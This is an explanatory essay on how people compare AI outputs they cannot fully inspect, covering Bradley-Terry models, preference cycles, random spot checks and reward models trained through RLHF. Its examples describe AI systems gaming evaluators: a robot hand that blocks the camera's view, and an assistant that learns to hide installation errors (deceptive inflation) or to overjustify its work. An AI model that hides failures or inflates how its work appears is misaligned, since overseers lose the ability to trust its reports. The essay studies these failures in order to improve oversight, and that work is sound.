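# How people compare AI outputs they cannot fully inspect

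## The setting: choosing between outputs from a partial view

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge which outputs are good, usually through pairwise comparison, in which a person looks at two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train models, rank finished models and check work before anyone acts on it. A person can read two short answers in full before choosing. But AI systems now also write long research reports, whole programs and logs of tasks with hundreds of steps, and someone choosing between two of those often learns only part of what makes one better than the other.

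A *property* is a feature of an output that affects how good it is, such as its accuracy or, for a program, its security. The *evaluator* is the person who judges the output. A property is *visible* if she learns it before judging and *hidden* if she does not. She has a *partial view* of an output when some of its properties are hidden. *Full inspection* is the judgment she would reach if she knew every relevant property, and it is the standard for checking her judgment from a partial view.

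### Two reports and twenty minutes

Suppose a hospital asks an AI system whether a new blood thinner is safe for patients over eighty. It gets two reports, A and B, each forty pages long with about 150 references, and gives an evaluator twenty minutes to pick the better one. The hospital cares about accuracy (are the claims true?), sourcing (do the cited works exist and support the sentences that cite them?) and clarity (can a busy doctor follow the report?).

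The evaluator has twenty minutes for eighty pages, or fifteen seconds a page. She can judge clarity from a few pages of each report. She can open perhaps five of the 300 references, so she mostly has to take accuracy on trust.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between different reasons a property can stay hidden from her. The simplest is that nobody shows it to her. She sees the finished text of report A but no record of what the system read, so she cannot tell whether the system opened the studies it cites or took their findings from a press release. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT users were in this position when they rated answers with a thumbs up or down without seeing the web content behind them. Casper and colleagues give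 an example from robotics, in which evaluators watched flat images of a robot hand being trained to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the evaluators could not tell the difference.

Limited time can also keep evaluators from seeing properties of an output. Every reference in report A may be one click away, but an evaluator short of time will still leave 145 of them unopened. Casper and colleagues note that this has much the same effect as not showing the material at all, and that evaluators paid a fixed sum per example have a reason to cut corners.

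Evaluators may also lack the expertise to notice an error in what they read. Suppose report A pools six trials that measured bleeding in six different ways, so its headline figure means very little. The evaluator reads the passage on page 3 twice and sees nothing wrong with it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and others in which people had as much time as they wanted to check machine-written summaries but missed more than half of the critical errors.

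The cause of a partial view matters because the remedies differ. A log of the system's searches can show an evaluator what the screen left out, and more time or a helper can let her check the references she didn't open. These remedies do little for someone who can't recognise a bad meta-analysis. Casper and colleagues treat poor displays and limited time as problems that developers can work on within current methods, but they treat the inability to judge hard tasks as a fundamental limit. The cause also affects how people behave, because an evaluator knows that she skipped the references and can allow for it, but she may not know that she misread page 3.

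### Consistency and agreement

Her choices are *internally consistent* if they contain no cycles, such as preferring A to C, C to B and B to A, and if she makes the same choices when asked again. They show *agreement with full inspection* if the report she picks from a partial view is the one she would pick if she knew everything.

Adding a third report, C, and giving each property a mark out of ten shows how the two differ. We assume for now that the three properties count equally.

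| Report | Accuracy | Sourcing | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 9 | 18 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 4 | 22 |

On full inspection, C ranks first, then B, then A. An evaluator who judges by clarity alone picks A over B, B over C and A over C. All three choices are wrong, even though they are consistent with each other and she will make them again next week.

A colleague of hers checks some references when two reports read about equally well, but not when one is far clearer than the other. He checks references when comparing A with B and picks B, then does the same with B and C and picks C. A is so much easier to read than C that he picks A without checking. His choices form a cycle, but two of the three match the results of full inspection, while none of hers do.

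Consistency and agreement with full inspection are only partly separate. If full inspection is consistent, an evaluator who matches it on every pair must be consistent too. An evaluator who mostly agrees with full inspection can still be inconsistent, but only because the agreement is incomplete, as it nearly always is in practice.

Consistency is also much easier to measure than agreement with a full inspection. A developer only has to ask the same questions again, or ask about all the pairs in a set and look for cycles. Measuring agreement requires someone to do the full inspection, and sometimes nobody can say what it would conclude. The comparisons in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early experiment in training language models this way, had no "unambiguous ground truth", and people who understood the task in much the same way still disagreed a good deal.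 Agreement between evaluators is a weak substitute, since two people who both judge by clarity will tend to agree with each other even when a full inspection would show they are wrong.

### From choices to scores

The standard model of such choices dates from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It gives every output a score and makes the chance of choosing one over another depend only on the gap between their scores:

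P(x preferred to y) = sigmoid(β × (score of x − score of y)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, and turns a gap of zero into one half. The number β sets how closely choices follow scores. At β = 0 the evaluator chooses at random, and when β is large she picks the higher-scoring output almost every time. AI researchers often call this the Boltzmann model, or say that the evaluator is "Boltzmann-rational". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

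If β = 0.5 and an evaluator knows everything about A and B, the 3-point gap in B's favour means she chooses B with probability sigmoid(0.5 × 3), or about 82 times in 100.

Lang and colleagues extend the formula to an evaluator with a partial view. She forms a belief about what she cannot see and uses it to work out each output's expected score. These expected scores replace the true ones in the formula. Suppose she sees only clarity and expects each report to earn 6 for accuracy and 6 for sourcing. She then expects 21 points from A and 18 from B, and she chooses A 82% of the time. Her values and β have not changed. Her guesses about accuracy and sourcing are the same for both reports, so they cancel, and only clarity separates the expected scores.

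People do not choose exactly this way, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. They regard the assumption as optimistic because they expect real problems to be at least as bad as those the model predicts. The formula also implies that mistakes disappear as the gap becomes very large, but people keep making them at some steady rate, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that any given answer was random.

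Running the formula backwards, from choices to scores, creates a different problem. Suppose report D is identical to B except that its references are invented, so it scores 0 for sourcing. Under full inspection, the evaluator would choose B over D about 97 times in 100. If she opens no references, she will choose each equally often, and the formula will give them equal scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes this as an ambiguity between comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close and those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The standard model represents both as a small gap, and Xing argues that subtle failures of AI systems are likely to fall in the hidden kind.

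### Training on comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train models on human choices by using the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. The developer starts with a language model that can already follow users' questions. Next, the developer collects human comparisons and trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to score any output, adjusting it until its scores predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Finally, the language model writes many outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards outputs that score well.

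Reward models are used because people are too slow to judge everything a system does. Christiano and colleagues trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the systems did, and the reward model scored the rest. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found these easier to give than numerical scores in some tasks, and comparisons were just as useful for training. Evaluators compared pairs of clips that each lasted one or two seconds, and typically took three to five seconds to answer. If they could not compare two clips, they could say so, and the researchers left that pair out of the data. Evaluators compare forty-page reports on drug safety by much the same procedure, and the same formula is applied to their choices.

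RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method for tasks whose results can be checked outright. He describes the role of human preferences as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. This is awkward for the hospital because a report on a new drug has no known correct answer to check it against, so its accuracy and sourcing may influence training only through the same comparisons that reflect the evaluator's taste in prose.

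Research on this difficulty is called *scalable oversight*, which Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The paper also proposes choosing tasks at which specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current models fail, then testing whether some form of help lets the non-specialists match the specialists. The specialists' answers substitute for full inspection. In a first trial, people answered exam questions and questions about long texts under a time limit, with an unreliable chatbot to consult. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they had done without it.

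Two proposals aim to make a partial view sufficient. In *recursive reward modelling*, developers first train AI assistants on easier evaluation tasks, then use them to help people with harder ones. One assistant might check the hospital's references and another its statistics, and the evaluator would use their findings to choose. In *debate*, two models argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides after inspecting only what they bring up. The model arguing for B might point to a single reference in A that contradicts the sentence citing it, and the judge would open that reference.

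Both methods leave something for a person to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that these methods assume one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each small piece of the work, when even experts disagree on some pieces. They still think dividing the work is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open whether that holds for the hardest research tasks.

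### The Institute's statement of the problem

*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the general problem. It assumes that a model produces text, code or actions, and that one or more people say which outputs they prefer and perhaps how confident they are. The model knows more about the task than they do. Other AI systems may advise them, but these are also less expert than the model in training. Developers then use the judgments to train the model. The problem is how to make its outputs "ultimately good rather than bad" despite the judges' possible faults, which include limited attention, reasoning errors and moral blind spots.

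The hospital's evaluator fits this description, including her twenty minutes. One of the Institute's open questions is whether giving people longer to reflect helps or hurts overall, since they then have time for fewer comparisons.

The idea of full inspection depends on one more assumption in the list. The Institute supposes that outputs have an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even where nobody can discern it immediately. This is easy to accept for sourcing, because a reference either exists or doesn't. The same is mostly true for accuracy, although the truth about a drug may take years to emerge. The assumption is harder to accept for the total in the table, because the total depends on how much a point of clarity is worth.

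Bowkis and colleagues make a related distinction between crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, and fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which reasonable experts may differ. The assumption can still hold for fuzzy tasks. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, and a judgment can be flawed only if there is something for it to get wrong.

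Researchers at the Institute itself and their co-authors pose a more direct challenge. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, denies that human values are a coherent and unchanging target. Values depend on context, differ between people and cultures, and shift over time. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by much the same group, lists "plural and contested values" as a bottleneck in human supervision, separate from limited attention and the difficulty of checking expert work. More time and better assistants would ease the shortage of attention but would not settle whose values to use.

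If the assumption fails, we can still judge internal consistency, which concerns only how a person's choices fit together, but agreement with full inspection depends on whose weights we use. If clarity counts three times as much as each of the other properties, as it might for a doctor who will read the report between patients, the totals become 36 for A, 33 for B and 30 for C. This reverses the order, and the evaluator who went by clarity alone is now right about every pair. We can still ask whether her choices match those she would make after learning everything, or those the hospital would make, but the two answers may differ. If a person's own weights shift with the context, even her fully informed choices can contradict each other, so matching them no longer guarantees consistency.

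People who disagree about how to weigh the criteria should still agree on some comparisons. Report D matches B on accuracy and clarity but is much worse on sourcing because its references are invented, so anyone who gives sourcing any weight should prefer B. An evaluator who favors the two equally has missed something, whatever her values are.

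## When partial views give consistent choices, and when they give cycles

The evaluator who judged the hospital's reports by clarity alone never contradicted herself, because she gave each report one value and kept to it. Her colleague's choices formed a cycle because his opinion of a report depended on which other report lay next to it. (The marks and calculations in the examples below are the author's own, except where a named work supplies them.)

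### One value per output

Suppose an evaluator estimates how good each output is from what she can see of it, and picks the one with the higher expected value. If she prefers A to B and B to C, then A's expected value must be higher than C's, so she also prefers A to C. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, made this point about any model of choice that gives each option a single value. It doesn't matter where the values come from. Even if she rated reports by their length, or assumed that every reference was genuine when half were invented, her choices would never form a cycle.

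Conversely, if choices among a finite set of outputs contain no cycles, some set of scores reproduces them. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) similarly prove that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no *Condorcet cycle*, in which a majority prefers each response to the next and the last to the first. A developer who finds no cycles therefore knows that some scores fit the choices, but not whether those scores are related to quality.

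The argument assumes that the evaluator sees the same things about A whichever report she compares it with, and that nothing she learns about B changes what she expects of A. The second assumption fails if B describes a large trial that A never mentions, because reading B should then lower her opinion of A. Comparing A with C, which also leaves out the trial, would not lower it. Her choices can therefore form a cycle even if she reasons well about every pair.

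The argument also leaves out noise. Someone who chooses between the options in each of three pairs by tossing a coin will produce a cycle one time in four. Tversky therefore counted a person as preferring A to B only if she chose A more than half the time over many repetitions. In the Bradley-Terry model, preferences defined this way never form a cycle.

### Comparing only what two outputs share

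Suppose three specialists mark three new reports, again called A, B and C, but each specialist has time to mark only two of them. A fact-checker marks accuracy, a librarian marks sourcing and a doctor marks clarity.

| Report | Accuracy | Sourcing | Clarity | Total, with 5 for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | – | 15 |
| B | – | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C | 7 | – | 3 | 15 |

An evaluator who has only these marks might compare each pair on the one property that both reports have a mark for. A beats B on sourcing by 7 to 3, B beats C on clarity by 7 to 3, and C beats A on accuracy by 7 to 3. These choices form a cycle, and because they involve no noise, she will repeat it every time.

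A more careful evaluator fills each gap with the mark she would expect of a typical report. If that mark is 5, every report totals 15 and all three pairs are ties. This assumes that the properties count equally and that a mark for one property doesn't help to predict another. Between A and B, A leads by 4 on sourcing, but A's accuracy is 2 points below what she should expect of B, and B's clarity is 2 points above what she should expect of A. The first evaluator ignored these last two differences, which together cancel A's lead.

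She can get a cycle without ignoring them completely. If she fills the gaps with 5 but gives the shared property even slightly more weight than the others, all three ties break in the same direction around the cycle.

If full inspection would rank the three reports without ties, an evaluator whose choices form this cycle is right about either one or two of the three pairs. When the expected totals are equal, that averages out to the same accuracy as tossing a coin, and nobody could do better with the marks available. The habit does harm once the expected totals differ. For example, if the librarian had given A a 6 for sourcing, she would still choose A over B, even though A's expected total would be 14 and B's would be 15.

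In *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice*, Kivetz and Simonson (2000) used this structure in experiments with health clubs and other products instead of reports, and some participants' choices formed a cycle. Kivetz and Simonson trace the idea that missing information might cause cycles to conversations with Tversky.

### Checking one property at random

Cycles can also appear when nothing is missing but the evaluator has time to check only one property per comparison. Take three outputs with these marks:

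| Output | Accuracy | Sourcing | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Each time she compares a pair, she draws a property at random, checks it in both outputs and picks the output with the higher mark. X beats Y on accuracy and sourcing, so she picks X over Y two-thirds of the time. Y beats Z on accuracy and clarity, and Z beats X on sourcing and clarity, so she picks Y over Z and Z over X at the same rate. Over many comparisons her preferences form a cycle, although all three pairs would tie if she checked every property and weighted them equally.

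This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with properties in place of voters. The outputs rank X, Y, Z on accuracy; Z, X, Y on sourcing; and Y, Z, X on clarity. Each ranking is consistent, but X beats Y on two of the three properties, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so choosing by majority gives a cycle.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, get the same two-thirds pattern from an academic adviser who always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer. She teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, and each building gives her a different but perfectly consistent ranking of the meeting places. They also set out how far such a mixture of rankings can go:

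P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The three probabilities around a cycle therefore cannot add up to more than 2. The random checker reaches exactly 2. The evaluator who compared only shared marks reaches 3, because she makes the same choice every time. A developer with enough repeated comparisons could use this difference to tell the two apart. If the three shares add up to well over 2, a changing choice of what to check cannot fully explain her choices, provided that the draw doesn't depend on which pair she is comparing.

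Liu and colleagues give a reason to expect cycles in any large set of outputs. They assume that each labeller ranks all the responses and that the rankings come from a particular family of random models. With three or more labellers, the probability of at least one Condorcet cycle then approaches one very quickly as the number of responses grows. The same mathematics applies to properties if the outputs can be ranked on each property without ties and those rankings come from the same family of models. But one cycle in a large set is not much of a problem. In the simplest case, where the rankings on three properties are independent and every ranking is equally likely, a given trio of outputs has a one in eighteen chance of forming a cycle. Twenty outputs contain 1,140 trios, so about 63 would form cycles. The real number is probably lower, since an output that is good in one way tends to be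 good in others.

Bradley-Terry scores can represent the X, Y, Z cycle only as three ties. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a proof that fitting the model ranks outputs by their *Borda score*, the average chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. X beats Y two-thirds of the time and Z one-third of the time, so its average is one half. Y and Z also average one half. The fitted scores are therefore equal and predict a 50 per cent chance for every pair. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) states the same result for choices that depend on "hidden context", which here is the property she happened to draw.

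The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each output any score. The three ties also require each pair to be compared equally often. If nobody compares Z with X, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly and gives X the highest score. It then predicts that she would choose X over Z 80 per cent of the time, when she would do so 33 per cent of the time.

Some researchers want reward models to learn cycles because they consider cycles part of what people prefer. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits preferences into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they cannot. Adding the cyclic part to a small reward model improved its result on a standard test by 1.23 per cent. The preferences among X, Y and Z are entirely cyclic, so such a model could reproduce them. But it would then have learned how the evaluator divides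 her attention, since the three are equally good on full inspection. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. That could reflect a real preference or a shortage of time, and the choices alone don't show which.

### Tversky's thresholds

Tversky showed that people can produce cycles even when they can see every property. He described an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. She picks the candidate with the higher score if the difference is large, and the more experienced one otherwise. Tversky called this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. The hospital evaluator's colleague follows the same rule, with clarity in place of intelligence and references in place of experience.

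To test whether people use such a rule, Tversky made five gambles that ran in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, which made neighbouring chances hard to tell apart. He tried the gambles on eighteen Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed to follow the rule. Each of these students chose between every pair of gambles twenty times over five weeks.

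Six of the eight students showed cycles. One of them took the bigger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 per cent of the time. In interviews afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences were consistent.

Tversky found the violations statistically significant for five of the eight students, but later analyses found fewer. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, report that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his test and, after correcting it, could reject consistency for only one student. Using more accurate methods, Ranyard and colleagues put the number at three.

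Regenwetter and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't prove she ever held a cyclic preference, as the adviser shows. They tested data from many studies, including Tversky's, against the limit for mixtures of rankings, and found about as many violations as chance alone would produce. But Ranyard and colleagues cite a later Bayesian analysis that found strong evidence against a mixture for three of Tversky's eight students. Changing attention may therefore explain many of these cycles, but probably not all. We can't estimate from these results how often cycles occur in ordinary choices, because Tversky selected both the gambles and the students to make cycles likely.

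Tversky also proved that cycles can arise even when an evaluator knows every mark. Suppose she compares two outputs one property at a time, decides how much each gap in marks matters, and adds up the results. With three or more properties, she is certain to avoid cycles only if the weight she gives a gap is proportional to its size.

If she instead squares each gap, for example, so that big differences count for more, her choices among X, Y and Z form a cycle. X leads Y by 1 on accuracy and by 1 on sourcing but trails by 2 on clarity, and 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so Y wins. By the same arithmetic, X beats Z and Z beats Y. This cycle is the reverse of the random checker's, and it occurs even though she has inspected everything.

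Layout may affect which of these methods people use. Tversky argued, without testing it, that people would value each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time, and compare property by property when they see the properties one at a time. He also thought comparing property by property was easier. If he was right about layout, showing evaluators one complete report after another should produce fewer cycles.

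Tversky did not think shortcuts like the employer's were necessarily irrational, since they save effort and usually lead to a choice close to what the person wants. He wrote that they rely on the assumption that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". That assumption is less likely to hold when a model is trained on an evaluator's choices, because training can favor outputs that exploit the evaluator's shortcuts.

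### How often a consistent evaluator is right

Suppose now that an evaluator does give each output one value, so that her choices contain no cycles. How often will she agree with full inspection? For a pair of outputs, let V be the difference between them as she judges it from her partial view, and T the difference on full inspection. Assume that V and T are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two), that both average zero, and that their correlation is r. Then

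P(she agrees with full inspection) = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The formula can be derived geometrically. We can rescale V and T to have variance 1 and write T = rV + √(1 − r²)W, where W is a bell-curve variable independent of V. If we plot V against W, the points scatter evenly in every direction around the centre. V changes sign across one line through the centre and T changes sign across another, and the angle between the lines is arccos(r). Her choice is wrong in the two opposite wedges where V and T have opposite signs. These wedges take up a fraction arccos(r)/π of all directions, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

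To use it, we need r. If the hidden properties are independent of the visible ones, r is the square root of the share of T's variance that is due to the visible properties.

| Share of variance in visible properties | Correlation r | Agreement with full inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 60% |
| 25% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 75% |
| 75% | 0.87 | 83% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 97% |

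An evaluator who sees half the variance in quality is therefore right three times out of four, and many of her mistakes are on pairs that are nearly equal. Under the same assumptions, her choices achieve a fraction r of the average improvement that full inspection would give over choosing at random, which is 71 per cent when half the variance is visible.

Agreement depends heavily on whether the visible and hidden properties are independent. Suppose there is one of each and they vary equally. If they are independent, agreement is 75 per cent. If they have a correlation of 0.5, because careful writers also tend to be careful researchers, agreement rises to 83 per cent. If the correlation is −0.5, agreement falls to 67 per cent. If the hidden property has twice the spread of the visible one and the correlation is −0.8, the evaluator is right only 35 per cent of the time. She could be right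 65 per cent of the time by reversing her choices, but she would need some full inspections to know that she should.

Putting each pair in random order is an easy way to make the averages zero. The bell curve is harder to justify. It is reasonable when quality is the sum of many small things, but not when one invented trial makes a whole report worthless. If such reports are rare, an evaluator can agree with full inspection on nearly every pair and still miss almost all the cases that could hurt a patient.

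### Fixed and random inspection

An evaluator who can check only some properties or some parts of an output can check the same ones every time or choose them at random. Suppose quality is the sum of three independent properties with equal variance, one of which is accuracy, and she checks only one. By the formula, she is right 70 per cent of the time whether she always checks accuracy or picks a property at random for each pair. But her choices are sure to be consistent only if she always checks accuracy.

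Random checks become more reliable when a developer pools them. If many evaluators compare the same pair and each checks a property chosen at random, the majority agrees with full inspection about 84 per cent of the time. Pooling doesn't improve the result if they all check accuracy. The pooled random checks can produce cycles, as with X, Y and Z, but they agree with full inspection more often than the consistent choices made by checking only accuracy.

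Much the same trade-off applies to checking parts of a long output. Suppose a report has forty parts and the evaluator checks four. If she always reads the first four, she will find any flaw there but miss flaws everywhere else. If she picks four at random, she has a 10 per cent chance of finding a single flaw, wherever it is. To reach 95 per cent, she would have to check 38 parts. Widespread problems are much easier to find: if ten of the forty parts are flawed, a random check of four finds at least one 70 per cent of the time.

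This doesn't help much in choosing between two reports. Suppose one has four flawed parts and the other has eight. She checks four random parts of each, picks the report in which she finds fewer flaws, and tosses a coin if the counts are equal. She will pick the better report only 64 per cent of the time, because the counts are equal in about 40 per cent of cases. If a single flaw decides which report is better, she needs someone who knows where to look, which debate is meant to provide.

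Random checks are much better at measuring the average flaw rate across many reports. A reviewer who checks four random parts in each of 100 reports checks 400 parts. If 5 per cent of all parts are flawed, she should find about 20, and her estimated rate will have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. This assumes that flaws occur independently, and the estimate is less precise if they cluster in a few bad reports. It also assumes that she recognises the flaws she reads. If she misses half of them, she will report a rate of about 2.5 per cent, and checking more parts will make her more confident in that wrong figure.

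Random checks can also deter flaws, even though they miss most of them. Suppose the writer gains g by leaving a flaw in place, a random check catches it with probability p, and the penalty for being caught is L. The writer loses on average by leaving the flaw if p × L is greater than g. If the evaluator reads a random 10 per cent of the parts and recognises every flaw she reads, p is 10 per cent and the penalty must be more than ten times the gain. If she recognises only half of those flaws, p falls to 5 per cent and the penalty must be more than twenty times the gain. The deterrent also requires that the writer cares about the average outcome and can't predict which parts she will read. With fixed checks, p is zero for the parts she never reads, so no penalty is large enough to deter flaws there.

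A pairwise comparison limits the penalty for a flaw, because an output can do no worse than lose. A writer whose reports win half their comparisons can add a flaw, such as an invented but persuasive finding, that raises his chance of winning when nobody catches it. If being caught means certain defeat and p is 10 per cent, he wins more often overall if the flaw raises that chance by more than about 5.6 percentage points. To deter a more persuasive flaw, the hospital would have to check more parts or add a penalty beyond losing the comparison.

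The hospital can avoid the cycles and keep most of the benefit of random checks by waiting until a batch of reports is finished, drawing one set of properties at random, and having the evaluator check that same set in every report. Each report then has one value throughout the batch, so her choices are consistent. The writers still cannot know in advance what she will check, and over many batches she checks every property.

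## What a reward model learns from partial views

If an evaluator gives each output one value, a developer can fit a reward model that predicts her choices perfectly. But its scores measure how good each output looks to her, so training on them pushes the system towards outputs that look good. Lang and colleagues work out the consequences for a system that acts over several steps, some of which the evaluator can't see.

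### From true return to apparent return

Let s be the full history of what the system did. The *return* G(s) is the total value of that history to the evaluator, and it is the sum of a reward for each state along the way. She doesn't see s. She sees an observation o, such as a log file, and several histories may produce the same log. Her belief B(s | o) is the probability she gives to each history after reading the log. The value she expects from a log is therefore

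(B·G)(o) = the sum over all histories s of B(s | o) × G(s).

She compares two logs by these expected values, using the sigmoid formula for an evaluator with a partial view.

The developer's algorithm takes no account of her belief. It treats each choice as a judgment of what the system did, when it was a judgment of what she thought the system did. Suppose the same history always produces the same log, O(s). With unlimited comparisons, the algorithm then gives each history the expected value of its log, apart from a constant that makes no difference to what training favors:

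G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

A *policy* is a rule for what the system does in each situation. Its true average, J, is the average of G over the histories it leads to, and its apparent average, J_obs, is the average of G_obs. The evaluator wants the policy with the highest J, but training optimizes for J_obs.

B·G gives every log a single value, so the evaluator's preferences cannot form a cycle. Every failure in this model therefore occurs with an internally consistent evaluator.

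### Hiding an error message

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Installing the driver earns 1 point, installing CUDA successfully earns another 10, and a failed attempt loses 5 points. After installing the driver, the assistant can stop, or it can try to install CUDA openly, in which case the log records success or failure. It can also try to install CUDA with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves no trace. The evaluator deducts a further r points for a hidden failure.

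A log that records only the driver can mean that the assistant stopped or that it hid a failure. Let h, her suspicion, be the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she reads such a log. She then values the log at 1 − h(5 + r). With r = 1 and a suspicion of 50 per cent, that value is −2, although stopping is really worth 1 and a hidden failure −5.

The table gives the averages for each policy when r = 1.

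| Chance that CUDA installs | Policy | True average | Apparent average, 50% suspicion | Apparent average, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Install openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Install, hiding errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| 10% | Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Install openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Install, hiding errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

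When CUDA installs half the time, the best policy is to install it openly. An evaluator with 50 per cent suspicion that a log with nothing about CUDA hides a failure trains the assistant to hide errors, while one with 90 per cent suspicion trains it to install openly. The switch comes where she rates such a log as low as an open failure, which is worth −4. If h is her suspicion and r is how much worse she rates a hidden failure than an open one, solving 1 − h(5 + r) = −4 gives h = 5/(5 + r). Because r is multiplied by h, her dislike of hidden failures affects training only to the extent that she suspects them. The threshold is about 83 per cent when r = 1 and 50 per cent when r = 5. If she rates a hidden failure no worse than an open one (r = 0), hiding errors looks better unless she is certain that the log hides a failure.

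When CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the best policy is to stop, but training never produces that policy, however suspicious the evaluator is. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because a failed installation with hidden errors leaves the same log as stopping, while a successful one leaves a much better log. At 50 per cent suspicion, the assistant learns to hide errors. At 90 per cent, it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look like hiding an error.

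No single level of suspicion is accurate for every policy. If the assistant always stops after installing the driver, a suspicion of zero is accurate. If it always hides its errors, the CUDA installation failed whenever the log doesn't mention CUDA, and the accurate figure is 100 per cent. Lang and colleagues show that an ideal reasoner who knew the policy would judge correctly on average, so J_obs would equal J. They call this case unrealistic. Such a reasoner could also estimate the policy's value without reading any logs.

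### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each history. The *overestimation error* E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging these over the histories that a policy leads to gives the policy's own two errors. They then name two ways in which a policy can compare badly with a reference policy:

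- It shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher and its apparent average J_obs is also higher.
- It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower but its true average J is also lower.

In the first half of the table, at 50 per cent suspicion, the assistant that hides errors shows deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates each hidden failure by 3 points, and failures happen half the time, so her average overestimate is 1.5 points. She never overestimates the assistant that installs openly.

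In the second half, at 90 per cent suspicion, the assistant that installs openly shows overjustification. The evaluator would underestimate the value of stopping by 5.4 points. Installing openly removes that error but actually loses 3.5 points. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work he did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

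The paper's main theorem (4.5) connects these definitions to training. It assumes that each history always produces the same log. Under that assumption, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

The proof is short. For any history, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, because at most one of the errors is above zero. Averaging over histories gives

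J_obs − J = (average E⁺) − (average E⁻).

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that training selects raises J_obs and lowers J, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, which requires the average overestimation error to rise or the average underestimation error to fall. If overestimation rises, the policy meets the definition of deceptive inflation, since J_obs has also risen. If underestimation falls, it meets the definition of overjustification, since J has also fallen.

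The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions. If a policy looks better than another but is worse, it must have widened the gap between how good it looks and how good it is, and the theorem identifies the two ways this can happen. It doesn't estimate how often this happens or how much harm it does. It assumes unlimited comparisons and training that finds the best policy by the measure being optimized. "Deceptive" describes an effect on the evaluator's estimates, so the definition applies whether or not the system represents anything about her beliefs.

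The size of the errors is also a poor guide to whether the training went wrong. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the selected action is better than it looks but not the best available. The best action isn't selected because it looks the same as a disastrous one. In another case, the selected action is worse than it looks but is still the best available.

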